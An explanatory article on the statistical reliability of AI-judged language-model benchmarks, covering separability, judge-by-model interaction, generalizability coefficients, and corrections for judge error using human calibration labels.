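| Measure | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% (166 pairs) | 83.2% (158 pairs) | 22.6% (43 pairs) |
| Agreement with human votes | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Rank correlation with human votes | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

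Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. MT-Bench does almost as well as Arena-Hard on this measure, although it separated only about a quarter as many pairs of models. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, but most of the gaps between them were within its margin of error, so the builders considered rank correlation alone a poor guide.

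The bootstrap gives a probability that one model is better than another, and the Brier score is the average squared error of those probabilities when checked against the human ranking. Assigning 50% to every pair would score 0.25. AlpacaEval 2 scored worse than MT-Bench despite separating far more pairs, presumably because it more often gave a high probability to the wrong order.

Human votes separated 85.8% of the model pairs, slightly fewer than Arena-Hard did. The agreement score leaves out the remaining pairs, so it doesn't measure how well the benchmark ranks the models that voters found hardest to tell apart.

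All these figures are for the original Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Version 2.0 uses a newer baseline, o3-mini, and Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 as the judge.

### Why Arena-Hard separated more models than MT-Bench

Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and MT-Bench has 80, which would alone make Arena-Hard's confidence intervals about 2.5 times narrower. Arena-Hard's prompts are also harder, and its judge compares answers in pairs, which avoids the problem of strong models crowding near the top of MT-Bench's rating scale.

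Li and colleagues measured the effect of the harder prompts by running the same pairwise procedure on two sets of 500 random prompts from Chatbot Arena. The random sets separated 74.7% and 76.3% of model pairs, compared with 80.5% for Arena-Hard when the judge saw each pair of answers in only one order. Most of Arena-Hard's advantage over MT-Bench therefore probably came from the number of prompts and the pairwise format. The harder prompts had a larger effect on agreement with human votes, which was 84.2% for Arena-Hard but only 57.5% and 66.1% for the random sets.

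The benefit of pairwise verdicts depends on the judge. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 18 models while varying the prompts, the judge and the scoring format. When Llama-3.1-70B judged the Arena-Hard prompts, simple win-or-lose verdicts gave a rank correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.69 for average ratings. With the stronger GPT-4o as the judge, ratings did slightly better than win-or-lose verdicts (0.96 against 0.94). Arena-Hard's five-point preference scale generally did worse than win-or-lose verdicts. The choice of prompts had a more consistent effect. With GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the Arena-Hard prompts matched human rankings better than AlpacaEval's in every format.

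### Close models on a wide scale

A benchmark can have high separability and still fail to separate any model from its neighbours. Suppose 20 models are spaced 3 points apart, each with an interval of 2.5 points to either side. Neighbouring models' intervals overlap, because the scores are less than 5 points apart. All other pairs are at least 6 points apart, so the benchmark separates 171 of the 190 pairs. Its separability is 90%, higher than Arena-Hard's, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a new model is better than the one just below it.

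The 20 models in the 2024 study were similarly spread out. On Li and colleagues' leaderboard, Vicuna-33B has a win rate of 8.6% and Claude 3 Opus has 60.4%. That leaderboard also covers other models, and five models at the top are within 1.7 points of each other (77.6% to 79.3%), with all their intervals overlapping. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, which lists 72 models, third, fourth and fifth place are 0.2 points apart.

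Separability also depends on which models are compared. A few months later, Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024) calculated it for ten highly rated models in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*. It fell to 80% for Arena-Hard and 73.3% for AlpacaEval 2, but rose to 100% for Chatbot Arena, which had many more comparisons and more varied opponents.

Rank correlation has the same weakness. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on judging search engines, warns that adding systems of widely varying quality can inflate the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that even a simple program that looked for the reference answer in each response ranked models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, although it was much worse at marking individual answers.

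Gao and colleagues tested close models directly. They kept only pairs that human voters had clearly separated, then gradually narrowed these to pairs with similar Chatbot Arena ratings. Agreement with the human order fell sharply for almost every combination of judge and format. For GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval prompts, it fell 25 points (on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement) when the ratings differed by no more than about 40 Elo points. A 40-point lead means people prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time.

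More recent results also show that AI judges don't always agree with people. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), the median judge ordered 6 of 36 pairs differently from human voters. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covered marketing ideas, found that judges' rank correlations with human panels were typically 0.35 or lower.

The builders can answer that they never promised to detect every small difference between models. Arena advised readers to use the confidence intervals to decide whether two models differ, and argued that a good benchmark should show uncertainty about models that are similar. On this view, the top five models on the leaderboard, whose intervals overlap, are tied, and a developer can choose among them on price or speed. This answer is reasonable for choosing a model, but it doesn't support announcing that one of the five is the best.

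### Overlapping intervals and the choice of baseline

Separability can also understate how well a benchmark tells models apart. Two models whose intervals extend 2.5 points either side of their scores must be more than 5 points apart to count as separated. An unpaired test at the 5% level requires only 3.5 points, because two independent scores rarely have large errors in opposite directions at the same time. A paired test requires 2.5 points if the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and it would then detect every gap between neighbours in the example of 20 evenly spaced models.

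On Li and colleagues' leaderboard, Athene-70B leads GPT-4o mini by 2.7 points. Their intervals overlap, but with the same correlation, a paired test would need a lead of only about 2.3 points to separate them. The top five models would still be tied under this test. If the published intervals are too narrow, as the resampling method suggests, the true thresholds are higher in both cases.

The intervals also don't account for the choice of baseline. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ranked 20 models on the AlpacaEval prompts 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank every time. Some of these changes were probably chance swaps between close models, but the judge's preferences were also inconsistent. For example, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, so both should have done equally well against Claude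 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68% of those comparisons and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%.

The judge preferred model A to B, B to C and C to A on 4% of prompts when the three models were far apart and on 8.5% when they were close. Comparing every model with every other reduces the dependence on one baseline. Xu and colleagues found that this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, but it requires many more comparisons.

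### Criteria and overall verdicts

Even a correct interval describes only how precisely a benchmark measures the judge's preference. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined how that preference relates to the criteria a judge is supposed to apply. They used the Arena-Hard prompts with their own rubric, which covered correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge compared two answers on each criterion, considered how much each criterion mattered for the task and gave an overall verdict.

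They then used regression to predict the overall verdict from the five separate ratings:

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + error

A second version added squares and products of the ratings. If a judge bases its verdicts on the rubric, little of the variance in those verdicts should be left unexplained. The table shows how much the better version left unexplained.

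| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | not reported |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

The ratings for supposedly different criteria also rose and fell together, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. After Arena-Hard's method converted the verdicts into model scores, the regression explained 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues concluded that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the verdicts and produces a ranking that only looks stable.

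The unexplained shares of variance probably overstate how often judges ignore the rubric. The instructions required each judge to change the weights from task to task, but the regression used one set of weights for all prompts, so even a judge that followed the instructions perfectly would leave some variance unexplained. The software also failed to read about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's ratings in the tests without reasoning and recorded them as "no preference". These failures can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini, because they affected only 0.06% of its ratings.

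The 99.8% figure is even weaker evidence. A high figure is expected under the builders' argument, since averaging over hundreds of prompts removes errors that don't consistently favour one model. The mix of models probably raised the figure too. One set ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a model as weak as OPT-125M is likely to lose on every criterion.

The Arena-Hard team does not appear to have published a reply. The study used smaller or older judges than the original benchmark and a different rubric, so its percentages don't apply directly to the published leaderboard. But a similar problem appears in Li and colleagues' own results. When they instructed Llama-3.1-70B to answer in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 44.5% to 53.5%, a gap large enough to count as a confident separation even though the model was the same. Once they corrected for length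 and formatting, the detailed version scored slightly below the original.

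## The view that one judge limits precision at any number of prompts

Critics of single-judge benchmarks accept that adding prompts reduces chance error. But they argue that each judge rates some models higher than other judges would, and that this bias affects its scores on every prompt, so more prompts can't average it out.

A comparison by Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, shows the problem. Five models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions, and the same five models graded all the answers from 1 to 10. These are the average scores for the two best models:

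| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | +0.19 |
| Average | 8.75 | 8.72 | +0.03 |

Gemini 3 Flash scored both models about 1.8 points higher than Qwen did, which barely affected the comparison because both models benefited. GPT-5.2 was a stricter judge than Gemini, but it was much less strict with its own answers, and that reversed the order. A developer who used only GPT-5.2 as the judge would have announced a clear win for GPT-5.2, and adding more questions would have made the win look more certain.

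### Splitting a score into parts

Generalizability theory separates these effects. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced it in 1963, and education researchers use it for exams in which several examiners mark the same essays. Applied to a benchmark, it treats each score as a sum:

score = average + m + p + j + mp + mj + pj + mpj + e

The letters stand for the model, the prompt and the judge. A combination such as mj is an interaction, meaning the part of the score specific to that pairing of model and judge. The last term, e, is repeat noise.

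| Part | What it captures | Effect on the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Model (m) | How good the model is, averaged over judges and prompts | The difference the benchmark is meant to measure |
| Prompt (p) | Some prompts are harder | Cancels |
| Judge (j) | Some judges are stricter | Cancels |
| Prompt and judge (pj) | A judge is strict on certain prompts | Cancels |
| Model and prompt (mp) | A model does unusually well on certain prompts | Shrinks with more prompts |
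| Model and judge (mj) | A judge favours or penalises a certain model | Shrinks only with more judges |
| All three (mpj) | A judge favours a model on certain prompts | Shrinks with more prompts or judges |
| Repeat noise (e) | A judge scores the same answer differently the next time | Shrinks with more prompts, judges or repeats |

Three of the parts cancel because both models answer the same prompts and are scored by the same judge. This is the paired comparison from the first view, with the judge added.

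Differences in strictness don't cancel if different judges grade the two models. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, the judges differed in strictness by up to a third of the full range of ability among the models. *GIM* estimates each judge's strictness and subtracts it, but this works only for the five judges it calibrated. A leaderboard that switches to a new judge therefore can't directly compare new scores with old ones.

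To estimate the size of each part, researchers have several judges score every model on every prompt, preferably more than once, because without repeats they can't tell the three-way interaction from repeat noise. They can then use these estimates to calculate the error for any planned number of prompts and judges.

### The single-judge ceiling

Write σ² for the variance of each part, and suppose that n_p prompts, n_j judges and n_r repeats go into each model's score. The error variance of one score, counting only the parts that matter in a comparison, is

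E = σ²(mp)/n_p + σ²(mj)/n_j + σ²(mpj)/(n_p n_j) + σ²(e)/(n_p n_j n_r)

The variance of the gap between two models is 2E, because both scores contribute error. The number of prompts divides every term except σ²(mj)/n_j, the model-by-judge interaction. With one judge and unlimited prompts, the other three terms disappear and this one remains at its full size. A gap then has to exceed

1.96 × √(2σ²(mj))

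to be statistically significant at the 5% level, however many prompts the benchmark has.

Researchers often express the same limit as a generalizability coefficient, which is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between models:

coefficient = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + E)

If another team repeated the benchmark with new prompts and a new judge, the correlation between the two sets of scores would be roughly equal to this coefficient. A value of 0.8 is a common standard for a reliable test. With one judge and unlimited prompts, the coefficient rises to

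ceiling = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mj))

One judge can therefore reach 0.8 only if the interaction variance is at most a quarter of the variance between models.

Zhu and colleagues found the same limit when they added answers instead of prompts. They picked one of their five judges at random, had it grade more and more answers to each MT-Bench question, and checked whether it ranked the same model first as the full panel did. It ranked a different model first about half the time, whether it graded 5 answers per question or 50. On MindEval, a mental-health benchmark where the best model had a larger lead, this happened about 20% of the time, and grading more answers didn't reduce it either.

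### How large the interaction is

The algebra is standard, so the dispute is about the size of the interaction. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measures it using about 350,000 judgments. Anand tested 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) on samples of 17 to 42 prompts from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Nine judges rated each answer three times on a scale of 0 to 5, using one general rubric throughout. A slightly different group of systems also answered 30 prompts that Anand had selected because they separated models well in a pilot.

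Six of the judges were current models from two developers. Anand added three others: a deliberately weak judge, an older model of the kind published papers often used, and a copy of one of the six accessed through a different provider. He treats the six current judges' results as the main ones, since few people would choose the other three today.

| Prompts from | Minimum detectable difference, 30 prompts | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (nine / six) |
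|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |
| Anand's selected set | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |

The minimum detectable differences are in points on the 0–5 scale and assume one run with one judge drawn from the nine. They are more lenient than those in the discussion of sample size because Anand uses a 5% significance test with no allowance for power. Requiring 80% power raises the range from 0.58 to 1.24 points to 0.83 to 1.77 points.

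The MT-Bench figures show why extra prompts help so little. They imply a variance of 0.044 between systems and 0.029 for the model-by-judge interaction. The other variances are larger: 0.286 for model and prompt, 0.267 for the three-way interaction and about 0.1 for repeat noise. But with 30 prompts, these three together contribute only 0.653 / 30, or 0.022, which is less than the model-by-judge interaction. Going from 30 prompts to MT-Bench's 80 lowers the minimum detectable difference from 0.63 to 0.54, and unlimited prompts would lower it to about 0.47. Adding a second judge and keeping the original 30 prompts lowers it nearly as much, to 0.48.

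Adding judges isn't always so much more efficient. On the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, Anand calculates that one judge with 153 prompts does as well as two judges with 30. On MT-Bench, the best design for 120 judge calls was 30 prompts and four judges, and the best for 1,080 calls was 108 prompts and ten judges. For a fixed number of calls, having each judge score an answer once was always better than having it score the same answer repeatedly.

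All these results depend heavily on the choice of judges. With the nine judges, none of the four sets reaches 0.8 with a single judge. With the six current judges, three sets do, and MT-Bench falls just short. If the variance between systems stayed the same, MT-Bench's higher ceiling would imply a minimum detectable difference of about 0.29 with unlimited prompts, instead of 0.47. The limit still exists, but much of its size in the first analysis came from judges that Anand included to make the panel more varied.

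The disagreement between the original and the copy reached through another provider was only 1.4% to 5.0% as large as the disagreement between distinct current models, so the interaction depends on which model does the judging and hardly at all on where it runs.

Human judges have the same problem, and in one comparison theirs was worse. On SummEval, a collection of article summaries, Anand divided the interaction variance by the variance between summarisation systems. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. He cautions that the comparison covers one dimension of one dated task and probably favours the AI judges.

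### Close models and related models

Like separability, the ceiling depends on which models are compared. Including very different models increases the variance between models, which raises the ceiling without making the judge better at telling two close ones apart. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between models accounted for 2.8% of score variance on MT-Bench, down from 4.5%. On Arena-Hard the share was still 15.7%.

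The ceilings also describe how well a benchmark separates systems, meaning models combined with prompt configurations. On MT-Bench, more than half the variance between systems came from the configurations rather than the models. When Anand calculated the nine-judge ceiling for separating the 14 models instead, it fell from 0.600 to 0.404 on MT-Bench and from 0.706 to 0.567 on AlpacaEval 2.

The minimum detectable difference is a better guide for close models because it doesn't include the variance between models. Anand also prefers it because his estimate of it is accurate to about 7%, while his estimate of the variance between models could be off by more than 100%.

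But this measure may be too pessimistic when a developer compares a new model with its predecessor. The factor of 2 in the formula assumes that the two models are unrelated. Two versions of the same model probably write in similar ways, so a judge that scores one highly will tend to score the other highly, and part of the interaction will cancel. Anand compared separate sets of answers from the same system, the extreme case of similarity, and found a significant difference only 2.5% of the time, half the intended rate. His data don't show how much of the interaction cancels between successive versions, which is the comparison that developers announce most often.

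### Other ways of scoring

Because Anand's general rubric differs from MT-Bench's, he repeated the MT-Bench test with the benchmark's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the 38 systems, 33 prompts and eight judges shared by both versions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 prompts fell from 18 to 3.

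Most of this improvement came from a wider spread of scores. On a common 0–5 scale, the minimum detectable difference fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, but the variance between systems roughly doubled, so two systems' scores were typically about 40% further apart.

This test also shows how quickly the number of prompts needed rises near a ceiling. With MT-Bench's own protocol, one judge needs 77 prompts to reach a coefficient of 0.75, while two judges need 30. One judge needs 209 prompts to reach 0.78 and cannot reach 0.80 with any number. When Anand used all the data he had collected instead of the matched part, the ceiling was 0.804 and reaching 0.80 would take 860 prompts, so figures this close to a ceiling are too unstable to plan a benchmark around.

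Pairwise comparison made a much larger difference. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts. He showed each pair in both orders because the judges favoured whichever answer came first. After he removed incomplete data, 11 systems and 19 prompts remained. The variance between systems was 0.0801 and the interaction variance was 0.0011, so the ceiling was

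0.0801 / (0.0801 + 0.0011) = 0.986

with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Without the 2023 models, it was still between 0.954 and 0.974. Anand concludes that the low ceilings belong to pointwise scoring with a general rubric, and that judges agree much more closely on which of two answers is better than on what score an answer deserves.

A ceiling of 0.986 doesn't show that one judge can tell close systems apart, because these systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87% and the judges were agreeing about large differences. With one judge, the minimum detectable difference in win rate was 19.1 percentage points for 30 prompts and 10.1 for 500, again with a 5% test and no allowance for power.

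By Anand's own estimates, the interaction makes up about 83% of the error variance at 500 prompts, although he attributes the remaining uncertainty to the small number of prompts. With unlimited prompts, the minimum detectable difference would still be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or 9.2 points. This figure is rough, since using only one presentation order or leaving out the oldest models gives limits between about 5 and 13 points. Relative to the spread between systems, this is far better than pointwise scoring, but still much coarser than the two- or three-point leads between neighbours on a leaderboard.

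### Confidence intervals that get worse with more data

If an analyst calculates a confidence interval without accounting for the choice of judge, adding prompts narrows the interval around one judge's result and makes it less likely to contain the value that judges in general would give.

Messing (2026) observed this with Chatbot Arena data in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. As he added matches, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often, while intervals that allowed for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions still contained it 95% of the time. Messing calls his approach "total evaluation error", after a similar framework for opinion surveys, and estimates how much each decision in an evaluation adds to the uncertainty.

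In his tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. The safety test used 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark for harmful responses. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the error variance, and another 29% came from judges reacting differently to particular answers or instructions. Variation between repeats of the same judgment contributed less than 0.5%.

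Messing then found that using three judges and three versions of the instructions, with no repeats, cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one version, but cost nine times as much. A design with five versions and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only a further 5%. When he kept the budget fixed and used fewer answers to pay for more judges, the error fell by 9%.

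These safety figures measure the uncertainty in a score itself, such as the share of answers that are safe. A strict judge lowers that share, so its strictness counts as error. That error would cancel in a comparison between two models, and Messing acknowledges that his framework doesn't capture the interaction between the model and the judge. His 53% to 70% therefore can't be applied to gaps between models. For gaps, Anand reports that bootstrapping only the prompts produces margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points, when the correct margins are 0.58 to 1.24 points.

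### One named judge or judges in general

Defenders of single-judge benchmarks can reply that designers choose the judge deliberately, not at random, and publish its name, and that the score is by definition that judge's rating of the answers. On this view, the judge's tendency to rate a particular model highly is part of the score rather than an error in it.

Some researchers limit their claims in this way. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) takes the judge's criterion as given and studies only how to estimate its verdicts. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a judge as a specific combination of model version, instructions and software settings, and restricts its tests to named combinations. Messing also treats the choice of judge as deliberate, since researchers usually don't want to generalise to a population of judges. His standard intervals allow for new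 judges, but he notes that they are too wide for a fixed panel.

Generalizability theory treats the judge as "fixed" if the claim concerns only the judges that did the scoring, and as "random" if they represent others that could have done it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the difference with simulated ratings of 120 requests written by learners of English. With three AI judges and four versions of the instructions, the coefficient is 0.93 if the judges are random and 0.98 if they are fixed. Kishore considers both figures legitimate, but the higher one supports only a claim about these three judges' ratings. NIST draws the same distinction for a benchmark's questions.

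The choice has a much larger effect on the confidence interval for a gap. The table uses the MT-Bench variances from Anand's nine-judge analysis and assumes that one judge scores both models.

| Prompts | 95% margin if the claim is about this judge | 95% margin if the claim is about judges in general | How often the narrower interval contains the gap for judges in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.41 | ±0.63 | 80% |
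| 80 | ±0.25 | ±0.54 | 64% |
| 1,000 | ±0.07 | ±0.48 | 23% |

Suppose a model leads another by 0.3 points on 80 prompts scored by one judge. The developer can say with confidence that this judge gives it higher scores, but not that another judge would. Using 1,000 prompts would make the first claim almost certain but hardly strengthen the second.

There is also a middle position, in which the claim is about the average of a fixed panel. Zhu and colleagues take this approach. If the panel has K judges in total and k of them do the scoring, the error variance from the choice of judges is

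(variance between judges / k) × (K − k) / (K − 1)

The error is zero when all the judges on the panel take part, and with two judges out of five it is three-eighths of what it would be with one. But the panel's average is then the definition of a good answer, and someone who would have chosen a different panel has no reason to accept that definition.

The fixed reading is reasonable for a leaderboard whose rules name the judge, just as a competition can have a winner even if other referees would have decided differently. Companies usually claim more when they announce new models. OpenAI presented GPT-5.5 Instant's 1.8-point lead on HealthBench as an improvement in the model. For a claim like that, the interaction is error, because ChatGPT users don't care how a particular grader scores the answers.

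Under the pass/fail assumptions used earlier, HealthBench's 5,000 prompts give a standard error of 0.71 points for the gap. The margin for one named judge is about 1.4 points, so the lead is significant. Now suppose that the choice of judge typically moves each model's score by 1 point in either direction (an invented figure). The margin becomes

1.96 × √(0.71² + 2 × 1²) = 3.1 points

and the lead is no longer significant. In fact, a typical shift of just over 0.4 points would be enough. Anand's estimate for MT-Bench is equivalent to about 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, or roughly 2 with the six current judges. HealthBench's detailed rubrics probably leave judges less room to differ, and GPT-5.5 Instant and its predecessor may share many of the traits that a judge likes or dislikes. Both would reduce the shift, but it would have to be very small for the lead to hold.

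A developer can't use one judge's scores to estimate the size of the shift. Estimating the interaction takes at least two judges, and two give only a rough estimate. But the developer doesn't need to run the whole benchmark several times. Messing recommends a small pilot with a broad set of plausible judges to check whether the choice of judge matters before paying for a full evaluation.

Even the wider interval accounts only for disagreement between judges. If all of them prefer longer answers, that preference raises σ²(m), the variance that is supposed to reflect quality, and makes the benchmark appear more reliable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, compares this kind of error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Kishore built such a preference into the simulated ratings, and neither the coefficient nor the usual measures of agreement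 with human raters revealed it.

Anand found a related gap between reliability and accuracy in the SummEval data. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the reliability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement with human experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), and the last few increases in judges and articles didn't improve it.

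## The view that small gaps can only be confirmed with human labels

Adding judges to a panel won't reveal a mistake they all make. Someone has to check the verdicts against human judgment. Supporters of the strictest view argue that a developer who hasn't done this for at least a sample of answers doesn't know how often the judge is wrong, or whether it is wrong equally often about both models. The model with the slightly higher score could then be better than the other, equal to it or worse.

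### How a judge's errors change a gap

In the simplest case, the judge marks each answer pass or fail, and two numbers describe its errors. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it fails, with human graders deciding which answers are correct.

Let θ be the model's true accuracy. The judge passes an answer either because the answer is correct and the judge recognises this, which has probability θq₁, or because the answer is incorrect and the judge misses the error, which has probability (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). The expected score is the sum:

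expected score = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. A model with true accuracy θ then has an expected score of 0.6θ + 0.3. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 72%, and one that is right 75% of the time scores 75%, so the judge reduces a true gap of 5 points to 3. As with win rates, errors that affect both models equally shrink the gap but keep the order.

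Now suppose that both models are right 70% of the time, but the second one's wrong answers are more convincing. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, while its specificity is 0.7 for the first model and 0.6 for the second:

- First model: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%
- Second model: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%

These are the same two scores as before, so nobody can tell from the verdicts alone whether the second model is 5 points better or just more persuasive when it is wrong.

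Adding prompts only makes the false gap look more certain. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, a typical 95% interval for the gap with 500 prompts runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points, which is inconclusive because it includes zero. With 5,000 prompts, the interval runs from 1.8 to 4.2 points, so the false gap appears real.

A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank two close models wrongly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge that agrees with the true labels on a share r of answers can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. In the worst case, it overrates one model and underrates the other by that amount, so only a gap larger than 2(1 − r) guarantees the correct ranking. At 85% agreement, the gap must exceed 30 points. Confirming a 2-point gap would require more than 99% agreement for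 both models.

Real judges rarely do that badly, but they can still put good models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, as the answer key. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, but on the rest, models lost points for answering correctly, and the resulting ranking of ten leading models differed greatly from the true one.

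*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, checked two AI judges against human labels. DeepSeek's verdicts matched the human ones 91.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5's matched 90.0%, but DeepSeek tended to be too strict and Claude too lenient. Switching from DeepSeek to Claude raised scores by 4 to 15 points. The switch didn't reverse any significant difference in the main comparisons, but it raised some configurations' scores by up to 11 points more than others', far more than a typical lead between close models.

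### Correcting a score

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the expected score can be solved for the true accuracy. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the result in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms:

θ = (judged score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, the first model's corrected accuracy is (0.72 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 70%. The second model's is (0.75 − 0.4) / 0.5, also 70%, and the false gap disappears.

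In practice, developers have to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. This adds uncertainty. If the judge scores n answers, and the calibration set contains m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers, the variance of the corrected score θ is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

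where p is the judged score and θ the corrected one. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this to either side. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for limited samples, such as adding one right and one wrong verdict to each calibration count.

Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the human labels. A weak judge makes the denominator small, which magnifies all three terms.

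In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the same judge passes 30% of a very large set of answers. They estimate that an interval less than 0.1 wide (10 percentage points) takes about 200 calibration examples. This case is unusual because a judge with a specificity of 0.7 passes 30% of wrong answers, so a score of 30% implies that the model got nothing right, and the interval is cut off at zero. Their formula gives a width of about 0.13 for 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so the estimate fits better if it means 200 of each. For a model that is right 70% of the time, an interval 0.1 wide takes about 540 examples in total.

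The correction does make the intervals reliable. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration examples, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at the few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error cancel. Lee and colleagues then used Chatbot Arena votes to estimate the win rates of six models from 2023. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they extended about 9 to 13 points to either side.

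### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It measures the judge's average error directly and subtracts it. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. The judge grades 5,000 answers and passes 72% of them.
2. People and the judge both grade another 500 answers, drawn at random from the same source.
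3. On those 500, the judge passes 73% and the people pass 71%, so the judge is 2 points too generous.
4. Subtracting 2 points from 72% gives an estimate of 70%.

If the judge alone grades N answers and people also grade n, the variance of the estimate is

Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

The second term is small when the judge is good, because the difference between the two verdicts is zero whenever they agree. For the judge in the running example and a model that is right 70% of the time, this difference has a variance of 0.16, compared with 0.21 for the human labels. PPI therefore needs fewer human labels than an average of the human grades to reach the same precision.

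With a poor judge, the difference can vary more than the human labels do, and PPI makes the estimate worse. A refinement called PPI++ solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled set)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones, and it gives an estimate at least as precise as one from human labels alone.

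The table compares the methods for the judge in the running example. Its figures are for models that are right about 70% of the time, with unlimited judge verdicts and different prompts for each model. Using the same labelled prompts for both models would usually lower the figures for a gap.

| Method | Human labels for a 5-point margin on one score | Human labels per model for a 2-point margin on a gap |
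|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 320 | 4,030 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 540 | 6,720 |
| PPI | 250 | 3,070 |
| PPI++ | 200 | 2,520 |

With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction helps. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers has to be right at least 85% of the time, and more often for models whose accuracy is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the judging was easier.

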